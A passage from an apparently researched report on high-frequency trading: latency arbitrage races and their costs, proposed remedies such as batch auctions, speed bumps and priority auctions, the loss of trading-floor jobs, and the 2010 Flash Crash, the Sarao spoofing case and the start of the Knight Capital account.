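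The profits also attract new firms. A third firm with the fast link would earn a third of $10 million, or about $3.3 million, which just covers its $3 million in costs. A fourth would cut each firm's share to $2.5 million, and all four would lose money. The market therefore has room for three firms, which together spend $9 million a year to compete for $10 million. This may help explain why MacKenzie found so few firms still competing to be fastest between Chicago and New Jersey in 2019.

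Budish, Cramton and Shim tested their argument on the E-mini and SPY, the fund that tracks the same share index, using data from 2005 to 2011. They looked for moments when one price had moved and the other had not yet followed, so a trader could profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit stayed near 0.08 index points throughout, which is worth about $4 on one E-mini contract or 0.8 cents on one SPY share.

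Competition cut these arbitrage opportunities to about one-fourteenth of their former length but left the profit on each about the same, as the model predicts. In most businesses, competition for an easy profit makes the profit smaller. Total profit averaged about $75 million a year, well below the ceiling of about $214 million a year implied by Laughlin and colleagues' estimate.

At $75 million a year, arbitrage on this one pair of prices would have taken four years to cover the cost of Spread's cable. But traders could use the same cable for many other pairs, and nobody knew how much all those races were worth in total.

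### The losers' messages

The public record of an order book does not show races because it leaves out failed attempts to trade or cancel. If five firms try to buy the same shares and four are too late, the record shows only the one trade. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used London Stock Exchange data that also included failed orders and failed cancellations. The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's markets regulator, used its legal powers to obtain the data. The data covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, for the 350 largest companies on the exchange.

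The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went after the same share at the same price, at least one of them was trying to trade, and some succeeded while others failed. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The time allowed between messages averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies listed in London, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two would have landed within 500 microseconds of each other on the same side of the book fewer than four times a day. The first successful message most often beat the first failed one by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median gap was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner reached the exchange after the loser but passed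 through the exchange's computers faster.

Races in an average FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the value traded. The average race was worth only about £2. Sniping was also less reliably profitable than in the model, since one race in five showed a loss a second later.

Six firms together won 82% of the races, and one of them was the fastest loser in 87%. These firms kept beating one another, as one would expect if they were almost equally fast. Four of the six mostly sniped stale quotes, taking about five times as much liquidity in races as they provided.

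In the five-firm example, the quoting firm cancels in time in one race out of five. In the London data, a cancellation won only one race in ten, even though a typical race had just three participants. This was because slower participants had posted 58% of the prices that snipers hit, and they attempted to cancel in fewer than 8% of races, compared with 35% for the six fastest firms.

Aquilina and colleagues extend the model to explain why slow firms would quote at all. In the example, a slow firm would earn the same $400 from investors but lose $40 in each of the ten races, so it would break even. All five fast firms could then snipe, and each would still earn $80. The spread would stay at two cents, and the full $400 investors pay would go to the fast firms.

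### What the races cost

The London races cost traders about 0.53 basis points (0.0053%) of the value of trades made outside the races. At that rate, a pension fund that traded £1 billion of shares would pay about £53,000, and someone who invested £10,000 would pay 53 pence. The researchers conclude that households need not worry about this when they save, but large investors lose meaningful sums.

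They estimated the total for Britain at about £60 million a year, based on the close day-to-day relationship between race profits and trading volume. Applying the same ratio to the world's stock markets gives about $5 billion. Their range is $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mainly on how close together messages must be to count as a race. Races made up 10% of trading with a window of 50 microseconds and 44% with a window of three milliseconds.

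The worldwide figure extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange in 2015 to markets with different rules, and it is hard to reconcile with what is known about American firms' revenue. The blog post *why is it hard for securities exchanges* (2019) quotes an estimate that American stock exchanges handled about $50 trillion of trading a year. At London's ratio of 0.42 basis points of all trading, sniping on those exchanges would be worth $2.1 billion a year, but Tabb Group put the entire revenue of American high-frequency market makers at $1.1 billion in 2016.

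Part of the gap exists because fast firms also snipe one another, so one firm's gain is another's loss. But in London only about a third of race trading was between the top six firms, and removing a third of the American figure still leaves about $1.4 billion. Either Tabb's estimate is too low or London's ratio is too high for the United States, so $5 billion is only a rough order of magnitude. The evidence that races are frequent and that a few firms dominate them is much stronger because it comes from direct counts.

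### The dispute over high-frequency trading's value

Defenders of high-frequency trading answer that investors pay far less to trade than they did when people ran the markets. In 2016 Bill Harts, who led an industry lobby group, called widespread latency arbitrage a myth. Trading costs did fall, and Hendershott and colleagues' study of automated quotes in New York is good evidence that algorithms caused some of the decline.

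Aquilina and colleagues accept that automation made trading cheaper, but argue that most of the improvement came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. On this view, investors gained a great deal when computers replaced people, but further increases in speed added little. The timing supports this view but doesn't prove it, because costs also had less room to fall once spreads had reached a cent or two.

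Weather provides a more direct test, because rain weakens the microwave signal between Chicago and New York. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, cite a study by Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov that found trading conditions improved when rain disrupted the links. Traders do not affect the rain, so something else about those days is unlikely to explain the improvement. If the fastest links had been helping investors, trading should have become more expensive when it rained.

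The London data give little support to another defence of speed, that it protects market makers and so lets them offer better prices. When snipers hit their prices, the six fastest firms lost 1.70 basis points and everyone else lost 1.93. The fastest firms cancelled more often, but most of the time they did not try, probably because the trade had already happened by the time they noticed the change.

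Sniping is useful because someone has to bring the price of SPY into line with the E-mini, and snipers do this by buying whichever is cheaper. But few investors would make a different decision if the prices matched after 7 milliseconds instead of 97.

Speed therefore made individual firms a lot of money but did little for investors as a group. This matters for AI forecasts because people often take fast adoption as a sign that a technology is very productive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar arms races in fields such as law, and researchers have estimated the cost of the one in trading. A law firm that buys a better AI system because its opponents have one may face the same choice as the two firms in the table.

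### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps 100 milliseconds, and treat them all as simultaneous. It would then find the price at which supply matched demand and carry out all the trades at that price.

A small lead would then rarely matter. A firm that is 100 microseconds faster than its rivals gains only if news breaks so near the end of an interval that only the faster firm can respond in time. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, this happens one thousandth of the time. Otherwise, all the firms can respond in time for the same auction, including a quoting firm that wants to cancel.

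The auction also changes what happens when a firm fails to cancel an outdated price. Suppose its offer to sell at $20.02 is still there when the share's value rises to $20.06. Four firms want to buy, and since arriving first no longer helps, each has to outbid the others. A bid of $20.03 loses to one of $20.04, and the bidding continues until the price reaches about $20.06. The quoting firm sells at roughly the right price, and a sniper no longer makes the $40 profit.

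Programs could still make markets and execute large orders, and investors would wait 50 milliseconds on average. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would have cut London investors' trading costs by 17%. They divide the 0.53 basis points lost in races by the cost of trading outside races, just over three basis points. This assumes competition would make market makers pass on the whole saving.

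That figure is a prediction from the model, and there is little direct evidence on batch auctions. In a laboratory experiment that Khapko and Zoican mention, Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas found that trading was easier in batch auctions than in a continuous market. A laboratory experiment cannot show what would happen if one exchange used batch auctions and its competitors did not.

Kuhle (2022), in *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage*, argues that batch auctions may restrict traders unnecessarily. Budish, Cramton and Shim found that 89% of the arbitrage opportunities in their data began with a price change in Chicago. Kuhle suggests that many of these changes happened because a large investor split an order between Chicago and New York, and the Chicago half arrived first. He would let investors set the exact time for each exchange to carry out an order, and keep the order secret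 until then.

Kuhle calculates that, with typical internet delays from Albany, New York, a fast trader could exploit 96% of orders sent to both cities at once. If the investor asked both exchanges to trade 150 milliseconds after she sent the orders, more than 99% would execute simultaneously. Scheduling the trades this way would have protected the broker in the earlier example, whose purchase at Exchange A gave away her order at Exchange B, but it would not protect a market maker when news moves the price.

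### Speed bumps

Some exchanges have tried a smaller change, called a speed bump, which holds orders for a moment before they reach the matching engine. Khapko and Zoican list these examples from before 2020:

| Exchange | Start | Orders delayed | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX, United States | October 2013 | all | 350 microseconds |
| Aequitas NEO, Canada | March 2015 | those that trade against a standing price | 3 to 9 milliseconds |
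| TSX Alpha, Canada | September 2015 | those that trade against a standing price | 1 to 3 milliseconds |
| Thomson Reuters, United States | June 2016 | all except cancellations | up to 3 milliseconds |
| NYSE American, United States | July 2017 | all | 350 microseconds |
| Eurex, Germany | June 2019 | those that trade against a standing price | 1 or 3 milliseconds |

Delaying only the orders that would trade against a standing price gives the firm that posted it a head start. With a three-millisecond delay of this kind, the quoting firm in the example could cancel its offer long before any sniper's order took effect. Delaying everyone equally does not change who wins the race: if all five firms' messages wait 350 microseconds, they still arrive in the same order.

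But an exchange cannot easily tell a sniper from an ordinary investor. On TSX Alpha, a market maker could see trades on other exchanges and withdraw its price while the speed bump delayed a pension fund's order. One study found that the speed bump made trading conditions worse, and another found no direct effect on the spread. Both results are hard to interpret because the exchange changed its fees at the same time. A 2019 study of IEX found tighter spreads after the SEC approved it as a full exchange.

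These studies measured the cost of trading, but they could not show whether firms spent less on speed, because firms keep their spending secret. Khapko and Zoican therefore ran an experiment with 56 management students at the University of Toronto. The students played in groups of three for 32 rounds. In each round, they received money, chose how much to spend on speed, and raced for a prize before a computerised market maker could cancel it.

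Without a speed bump, students spent 75% of their money on speed. A speed bump that delayed both the students and the market maker made little difference. One that delayed only the students cut their spending by about 20%, and longer delays cut it further. Most of the spending continued because the students were racing one another as well as the market maker. The delays lasted seconds and the players were students, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to what trading firms would do. The difference between the two kinds of speed bump is a better guide, because it follows from the same reasoning as the five-firm example.

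### Why exchanges keep the race going

Running an auction is not technically difficult for an exchange. The New York Stock Exchange holds one at the start and end of every trading day. But all 13 American stock exchanges used a continuous order book in early 2019, according to the abstract quoted in *why is it hard for securities exchanges*.

Exchanges make money from the race by selling the fastest access to their own markets. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) concludes that this income can keep an inefficient design in place even when investors would be better off with another. An exchange that switched to processing orders in batches would make its own colocation and fast data feeds much less valuable, while most of the benefit would go to investors and market makers. It might attract customers from its rivals at first, but the rivals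 could copy the design, and then all of them would have lost the income from speed.

The exchanges' position is similar to that of the Merc's brokers, who resisted electronic trading until other exchanges threatened to take their business. Competition made trading firms adopt faster technology very quickly, but it has not overcome the exchanges' own interest in speed, perhaps because no rival has shown that it can win much business by trading in batches, which would make the technology less necessary.

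### Selling the right to go first

An exchange could also sell priority directly. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) studies Arbitrum, which does this. Arbitrum is a blockchain network, a shared electronic ledger on which people trade cryptocurrencies. It used to process transactions strictly in order of arrival. Because delays on the public internet are unpredictable, traders who wanted to be first sent many copies of the same transaction, hoping one would get through quickly, and paid a fee for each copy that failed.

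In Capponi and Zhu's model, a trader's chance of winning equals her share of all the copies sent. N equal traders spend a total of (N−1)/N of the prize on copies, so five traders competing for $100 would spend $80 between them.

On 17 April 2025 Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which auctions a 200-millisecond head start for each 60 seconds of trading. Bids are secret, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Everyone else's transactions are then delayed by the length of the head start. According to the model, the losers have less reason to send copies of their transactions because they will probably be beaten anyway, and the money they would have wasted on copies goes into bids.

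Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four similar networks for two months before and after Arbitrum introduced the auction. Duplicate transactions on Arbitrum fell by about 0.7 standard deviations relative to the others, and the platform's revenue from the auctions and failed copies rose by about the same amount. When they looked at Arbitrum alone and allowed for trading volume and fees, duplicates fell by roughly 36% to 44%. Because only Arbitrum introduced the auction, anything else that changed there that spring could have affected the result.

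An auction like this might appeal to stock exchanges more than batches do, because it would replace their income from selling speed. Trading firms would also waste less money on cables and antennas. But the auction would not help the market maker with an old price of $20.02, because the firm that bought the head start could still buy her shares before she cancelled. Investors would still pay for her losses through the spread.

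## What happened to the people who traded

Much of the money investors saved when trading became cheaper had been income for brokers, specialists and market makers. Their jobs disappeared at different speeds, and the published figures variously count people on a floor, licences, firms or the staff of a single desk.

### Chicago's floors

By the end of the 1990s, about 50,000 people had jobs directly involved with Chicago's open-outcry exchanges, and perhaps 100,000 more depended on them indirectly, according to an unsigned article that MacKenzie cites. In early 2020, just before the pandemic closed CME's last pits, about 450 traders, clerks and other employees were on its floor on most days, according to a Chicago Tribune figure repeated in Hoosier Ag Today's *CME Group Permanently Closing Physical Trading Pits*.

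Subtracting the second number from the first would overstate the loss. The first covers all the city's exchanges and probably includes people who processed trades in offices, while the second is a typical day's attendance at one company.

Licences give a narrower count. People who fill customers' orders in a futures pit register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, as floor brokers, and those who trade there for themselves register as floor traders. The CFTC (2010) counted 7,114 floor brokers and 1,447 floor traders in September 2009. The CFTC's *Number of Registrants* (2010) lists 6,591 and 1,344 a year later, and *Futures Industry Registrants by Location as of October 1, 2010* (2010) places more than 60% of them in Illinois. In its budget request for 2014, the CFTC listed 5,650 and 1,102, which was 21% fewer in total than in 2009.

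That is a slow decline for an occupation that had lost most of its work. Trading in Eurodollar futures, which had the Merc's largest pit, had gone mostly electronic in 2004, five years before the first of these counts. People can stay registered without trading, so many of them probably had little to do.

### Why floor incomes fell so fast

Many pit brokers and traders worked for themselves. Peter Chelemengos, a former floor trader, recalled in an interview for the Futures Industry Association that there was no hierarchy or chain of command (Morrison 2015). Families passed exchange memberships down through generations. Melamed wrote that a broker's income depended almost entirely on open outcry.

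Suppose a broker fills 1,000 contracts a day for $1 each and pays $400 for a clerk and exchange charges, which leaves him $600. In the year to December 2004, Eurodollar futures trading outside Globex fell by about 60%. If his orders fell by as much, he would fill 400 contracts, collect $400 and take home nothing. A bank can keep paying a surplus trader for months while it decides what to do, but the broker would lose his income without anyone dismissing him. His departure would not have appeared in any announcement of job cuts, which is one reason the losses in Chicago are hard to count.

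The broker usually had no customers who would follow him, either. A customer telephoned a brokerage firm, and the firm passed the order to someone in the pit. If the customer preferred the screen, the firm could send the order to Globex and keep the account. Traders who dealt for themselves had no customers and made their living from the orders that brokers brought into the pit. When those orders stopped coming, these traders had few people left to trade with.

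### New York's specialists

The New York Stock Exchange's specialists worked for firms, some of them owned by banks or listed on the stock market, so their decline left better records. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2005 that the number of specialist firms had fallen from 25 in 1999 to seven in 2004. This was mainly because large firms bought small ones, so the number of people did not necessarily fall as much. The seven firms still employed 1,500 traders and clerks in April 2005, according to The New York Sun's *America's Stock Markets in Turmoil*.

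The specialists' business was already in trouble, though. Their revenue fell from $2.1 billion in 2000 to $902 million in 2004, even as the number of shares traded on the exchange each day rose by 40%. Over the same period, they went from an after-tax profit of $708 million to a loss of $38 million, although they would have made a small profit in 2004 without $109 million in fines for trading violations. The GAO blamed the move to decimal prices, competition from electronic markets and a fall in share prices that lasted from March 2000 to January 2003. So software was only one of several reasons that specialists were earning less by 2004.

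The heaviest job cuts came with the Hybrid Market, which let customers bypass the specialist. Louis Pastina, who ran the project for the exchange, accepted that the exchange might need two thirds fewer specialists, The Independent reported. In May 2007, four months after the exchange finished introducing the system, Boyd (2007) reported in *Floor Exits* that the number of specialists had fallen by more than half. Bank of America's specialist business had gone from 225 floor staff to 85 in a year. LaBranche, the largest firm, had gone from 330 people to 80, and one of its executives expected further cuts. Van der Moolen, a Dutch firm, had cut its operating costs from $225,000 a day to $75,000 and was still losing money. It later shut its floor business, becoming the second firm in two days to announce such a closure, according to The Independent's *Another NYSE firm quits floor trading*.

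Floor brokers and their assistants were leaving too. WatersTechnology's *UBS Cuts NYSE Floor Staff* (2007) reported that UBS cut 23 of its 30 floor staff in April 2007, including nine of its 16 brokers, and that most of the 23 posts were administrative. About 1,500 people worked on the whole floor in May 2010, half as many as a decade earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010). David Henderson, whose family had worked at the exchange for five generations, did not expect a sixth generation to work there.

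Like Chicago's brokers, specialists earned money only on trades they took part in, so they lost their income as their share of trading fell. They were on one side of 15.1% of share trading in 2001 and 10.2% in 2004. When the exchange was preparing to close two of its trading rooms, they took part in one trade in 30, down from one in seven five years earlier, according to Financial Planning's *NYSE Brokers Dwindle to 800*.

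In 2008 the exchange proposed to phase out specialists and create "designated market makers" in their place, as the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2008) sets out. The old firms and the banks then sold up, mostly to companies that traded by computer:

| Year | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | J.P. Morgan (the former Bear Wagner business) | Barclays |
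| 2010 | LaBranche | Barclays |
| 2011 | Bank of America | Getco |
| 2014 | Goldman Sachs | IMC |
| 2016 | Barclays | GTS |
| 2016 | KCG, formed by Getco's merger with Knight | Citadel Securities |

Barclays paid little for specialists' market-making rights. It bought those of Bear Stearns' specialist business for $30 million, two years after Bear Stearns wrote down the business's value by $225 million in May 2007 (InvestmentNews, *Bear Stearns writes off $225M for specialists*, 2007). LaBranche's rights cost it $25 million, according to The Trade. By February 2016, IMC, GTS and Citadel Securities handled about 90% of the exchange's listings (WatersTechnology, *Citadel Securities Becomes NYSE's Largest DMM, Acquires KCG's Business*, 2016). These electronic trading firms did the specialists' job under another name, with far fewer people.

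### From 600 traders to two

The most repeated figure about lost trading jobs is that Goldman Sachs had 600 share traders in 2000 and two in 2017. It comes from Marty Chavez, who had run the bank's technology and was about to become its finance chief. In January 2017 he told a Harvard symposium that the bank had "600 humans making markets in U.S. stocks" in 2000 and now had two people and a lot of software, according to Harvard SEAS's *An economy of algorithms* (2017). Business Insider India's *One statistic perfectly encapsulates the impact of technology on Wall Street jobs* (2015) had earlier reported a fall from 600 traders in New York to "fewer than 10". That report also drew on a conversation with Chavez, so the two are not independent.

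Chavez was counting only market makers in American shares, not Goldman's equity salespeople, its derivatives traders or its staff dealing in foreign shares. The claim became famous in a broader form a few weeks later, when MIT Technology Review (2017) described the 600 as the bank's whole New York desk for trading US cash equities (ordinary shares, as opposed to derivatives) on the orders of large clients. The same article reports that electronic trades brought in nearly 45% of cash equities revenue across the industry, so more than half still came from trades that people handled. Two people could hardly have handled Goldman's portion of those trades, which is a reason to prefer the narrower reading.

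The starting year also matters because 2000 was the peak of a share boom. That year Goldman paid $6.5 billion for Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, a firm that made markets both on and off the exchange floor. Goldman later combined the two firms' Nasdaq market making, which covered 5,500 securities (Goldman Sachs 2002). When Goldman sold its New York Stock Exchange unit in 2014, it expected the team, including the floor traders, to move to the buyer, according to Mondo Visione's *IMC Financial Markets to Become Designated Market Maker on the NYSE*. If the 600 included people from Spear, Leeds, then merging overlapping desks and selling a unit account for some of the fall.

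Even with these qualifications, the bank replaced most of a large, highly paid group of traders. MIT Technology Review reported that 200 engineers supported the automated trading, and that staff in equities sales, trading and research at the 12 largest investment banks earned an average of $500,000 a year. At that rate, 600 market makers would cost $300 million a year, and two market makers with 200 engineers would cost about $101 million. This is only a rough guide to the saving, because the average includes more senior jobs and the engineers may have had other duties. Chavez said that in currency trading, one engineer could consistently replace four traders.

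Trading desks for bonds and loans shrank more slowly. Goldman cut its fixed-income staff by 20% between 2012 and mid-2017, and its credit staff by 30%, according to eFinancialCareers (2017). Stricter capital rules after the 2008 financial crisis also gave banks a reason to shrink these desks, so software probably explains only part of the cuts.

### Jobs that vanished and jobs that changed

The work of runners and many clerks disappeared because computers now carried the messages. Most pit brokers' work disappeared too. Market making continued, but the work changed. Pit traders had two standard strategies. "Scalping" meant buying at the bid and quickly selling at the offer, and "spreading" meant trading futures with distant expiry dates and offsetting the risk in the nearest one. Chicago's new trading firms wrote programs to do both. The O'Reilly commentator says a trader is now someone who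 builds or configures machines that trade.

Traders who executed large orders at brokerage firms saw a more gradual change. The GAO found that several firms were giving routine orders to algorithms so that their staff could concentrate on complicated trades and thinly traded stocks. But most of the stock brokerages it interviewed employed fewer traders in 2004 than before 2001. Brokers charged about one cent a share for orders that a customer's algorithm sent electronically, against about five cents for orders their own staff handled, which left less money to pay traders. The same technology let each market-making firm handle more stocks. One firm went from 500 stocks to more than 1,500, while the number of firms making markets on Nasdaq fell from 528 in 1999 to 258 in 2004.

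New jobs appeared in programming and quantitative research. Chavez was about the twelfth person to join Goldman's "strats", a group of computer scientists who sat with the traders and modelled their business. By 2020 the group had several thousand members, he said in SALT's *Marty Chavez*. In 2017 about 9,000 of Goldman's employees, a third of the total, were engineers. Many of them had nothing to do with trading, since the bank also ran a consumer lending business entirely on software, so the 9,000 can't be compared directly with the number of traders who left.

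Official statistics don't show whether the new jobs outnumbered the old. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts traders and floor brokers in the same occupation as stockbrokers, investment bankers and other sellers of financial services, and counts a trading firm's programmers as software developers. A desk that replaces ten traders with three programmers barely changes either total. Growth in compliance work is also hard to attribute to automated trading, because banks hired compliance staff for many other reasons after 2008.

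### Whether the same people made the move

Some floor traders moved to electronic trading, and a few became very rich. Two Merc pit traders, Paul Gurinas and Bill Disomma, founded Jump Trading in 1999. That same year, Stephen Schuler, a Merc broker, and Daniel Tierney, who had traded on the floor of Chicago's options exchange, founded Getco. Lee Stern, who spent 50 years in the Board of Trade's pits, told Morrison that he was trading larger amounts on screen than he ever had on the floor.

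Another of Morrison's interviewees, Scott Shellady, was in London when LIFFE closed its pits. He thought the quick switch had helped because it forced people to adapt at once, whereas in Chicago they could "mill around and miss opportunities". This is plausible, because a trader with a half-empty pit to go to could put off learning anything else. One of MacKenzie's interviewees had a partner who still spent his days on the steps of an almost deserted pit. But Morrison spoke to people who were still prominent in the industry in 2015, and traders ruined by the London closure might remember it differently.

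Some of a pit trader's skills were still useful in electronic trading. Borsellino, who had traded in the S&P 500 pit, told eFinancialCareers (2016) that quick decisions and aggression still mattered, but that small traders lacked the money of the banks and hedge funds they now competed with.

The most systematic evidence suggests that people left. *The Effect of Pit Closure on Futures Trading* (Gousgounis and Onur, 2016) examined CME's futures markets between 2012 and 2016, around the closure of most of its pits, and found no evidence that futures pit traders had moved to the electronic market. By then, though, the pits had only about 1% of futures volume, and traders who could switch had probably done so years before.

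Bank employees had somewhat better chances, because their employer could find them other work. Credit Suisse fired seven of its New York floor traders and moved two to other jobs in the bank. The GAO found firms transferring share-trading staff to corporate bonds, credit derivatives and energy futures. Software had made less progress in those markets, so traders who moved could extend their careers without retraining in computing. By 2017 banks were automating credit trading as well.

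Pay stayed high for those who remained on the banks' desks. Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, told MIT Technology Review that managing directors at Goldman would probably earn even more, because there were fewer junior people to share the profits with. The only evidence of what the displaced traders later earned is anecdotal, and people who did well are more likely to tell their stories.

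Chavez, who has since left Goldman, gave the most recent account in a July interview with Newcomer (2026), published as *The Goldman Sachs Exec on AI*. He agreed that the bank's trading business employed "way more" people than it had 15 years earlier, and said that they did completely different things. This and his earlier figure can both be true, because the trading business includes bonds, currencies and derivatives as well as market making in American shares. He gave no headcount. Asked whether the same people had kept their jobs, he described a staff meeting in 2011, when he became co-head of the equities business. He had told everyone to program the computers or work with the people who did, and had promised to end the career of anyone he caught obstructing them. He said that some of those present still tell him they took the advice.

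## Accidents at machine speed, 2010 to 2026

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% in four and a half minutes, then recovered most of the loss over the next quarter of an hour. No news explained either movement. Two years later, a software mistake at the market maker Knight Capital cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. By contrast, most of the programs in the Flash Crash seem to have worked as their owners intended.

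### A fund sells 75,000 contracts

On 6 May 2010, violence in Athens over the Greek debt crisis had pushed down share prices abroad, according to CME Group's account of the day, and American shares were weak from the start. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies the company as Waddell & Reed.

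The official account is a joint report by CFTC and SEC staff, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in another study, *The Flash Crash*. The fund company used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Linking sales to volume normally helps hide a large order, but high volume does not always mean many willing buyers. Suppose 30,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the algorithm sells 2,700 in the next. If market makers then double the volume by passing contracts back and forth, the algorithm sells 5,400, even though no new investor wants to buy.

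High-frequency firms and other market makers bought many of the fund's contracts at first, but they could take on few more. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active high-frequency accounts together held at most about 4,000 contracts at any time during the four days they studied, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. As prices fell, the high-frequency firms sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had just bought. According to the official report, they then traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, largely with one another, and bought only about 200 more than they sold.

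By 2:45:28 there were bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The fund had been selling about 45 contracts a second on average, fast enough to use up the remaining bids by itself in 23 seconds.

CME's matching engine then stopped trading for five seconds, as it did automatically whenever waiting orders would have moved the price more than six index points at once. Traders could enter and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction, much like the batch auctions that Budish, Cramton and Shim later proposed. The E-mini had lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. It began rising almost immediately after the pause, and by 3:08 it was close to its earlier price.

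### One cent for a share of Accenture

The selling spread to shares through arbitrage. Traders bought the cheap E-mini futures and sold the index fund SPY or the individual shares in it. This supported the futures price but pushed share prices down.

The strangest prices came after the futures had started to recover. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Some market makers met their obligation to quote prices at all times by posting "stub quotes", such as a bid of one cent or an offer of $99,999.99, which they never expected anyone to accept. Once the realistic bids had gone, the matching engine paired the next market order to sell with the one-cent bid. Many of these sell orders came from private investors who had told their brokers to sell automatically if a share fell below a certain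 price.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Dividing trading among many exchanges may have made this worse, because each order book held only some of the bids. *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (Madhavan, 2012) found that measures of this fragmentation helped explain the extreme price movements.

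### The dispute over the cause

The size of the fund's order cannot fully explain the crash. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts when CME paused trading, and it sold the other 40,000 afterwards, while prices were recovering. The market could absorb the selling when there were enough buyers. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

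Kirilenko and colleagues asked whether high-frequency firms had made the crash worse by changing how they traded. They compared how the firms' holdings moved with the price, second by second, while the price was falling and over the previous three days. The pattern did not change significantly for high-frequency firms, but it did for slower market makers. Although high-frequency firms' share of trading fell from 34% to 29%, total volume more than doubled, so they traded more contracts than usual.

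These firms did not necessarily steady the market. On ordinary days, they bought heavily just before the price rose and sold heavily just before it fell, as snipers do. Doing the same on 6 May would have added to the pressure on a falling price, and their trading with one another gave the fund's algorithm more volume to match. The study covers only completed trades, so it cannot show how many bids the firms cancelled. It is also not independent support for the official report, which relied partly on an early version of the study.

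In a further study, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen point instead to a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. Yueshen explained in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. When the gap was widest, a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than she could sell SPY for. That is more than 100 times the typical profit Budish and colleagues found on this pair, yet traders did not take it quickly enough to close the gap. The fund could then sell only to the traders who remained in the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive.

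Traders may have held back because they no longer trusted their data. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades arrived later and later as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and the recovery started soon afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues could not tell whether the delays frightened traders away or the rush of trading caused the delays, and they treat the finding as preliminary. Still, it means that CME's five-second pause may not have been the only cause of the recovery.

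### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his bedroom in his parents' house in west London. American authorities accused him of helping to cause the crash by "spoofing", which means placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can trade against them, to give a false impression of supply or demand.

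The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) describes how Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders, usually at least three or four price steps above the best offer. Whenever the price moved, the program moved the orders within about half a second so that they were unlikely to be filled. Other traders' programs treated the orders as real supply and sold, which let Sarao buy at lower prices. Over about five years, he turned on the program 3,653 times and placed 19,888 of these orders, only 90 of which were even partly filled.

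On 6 May he ran it for more than four hours. His orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell in the order book, Hedgeweek reported. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m., about a minute before the steepest part of the fall.

In the settlement, Sarao accepted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. His admission is weak evidence about the cause of the crash, because a defendant has other reasons to settle and the terms forbade him from publicly disputing the findings. Over the whole period, the E-mini's price fell by slightly more than one step on average while his program was running, but on 6 May it fell by about 200 steps in three and a half minutes. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* also objects that he had done the same thing on many other days without causing a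 crash.

Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders that far from the best price affected later prices, and found little or no relationship. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, but they cannot rule out that some traders' programs reacted to his orders and left the market, so he may have made a fragile market slightly worse.

Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016 and admitted to making at least $12.8 million illegally, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. He had already spent four months in jail, and he helped prosecutors with other cases. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

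### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) documents the firm's mistake unusually well. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new programme for private investors' orders, and Knight had to update the software that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. This software divided each order into smaller ones. It also contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

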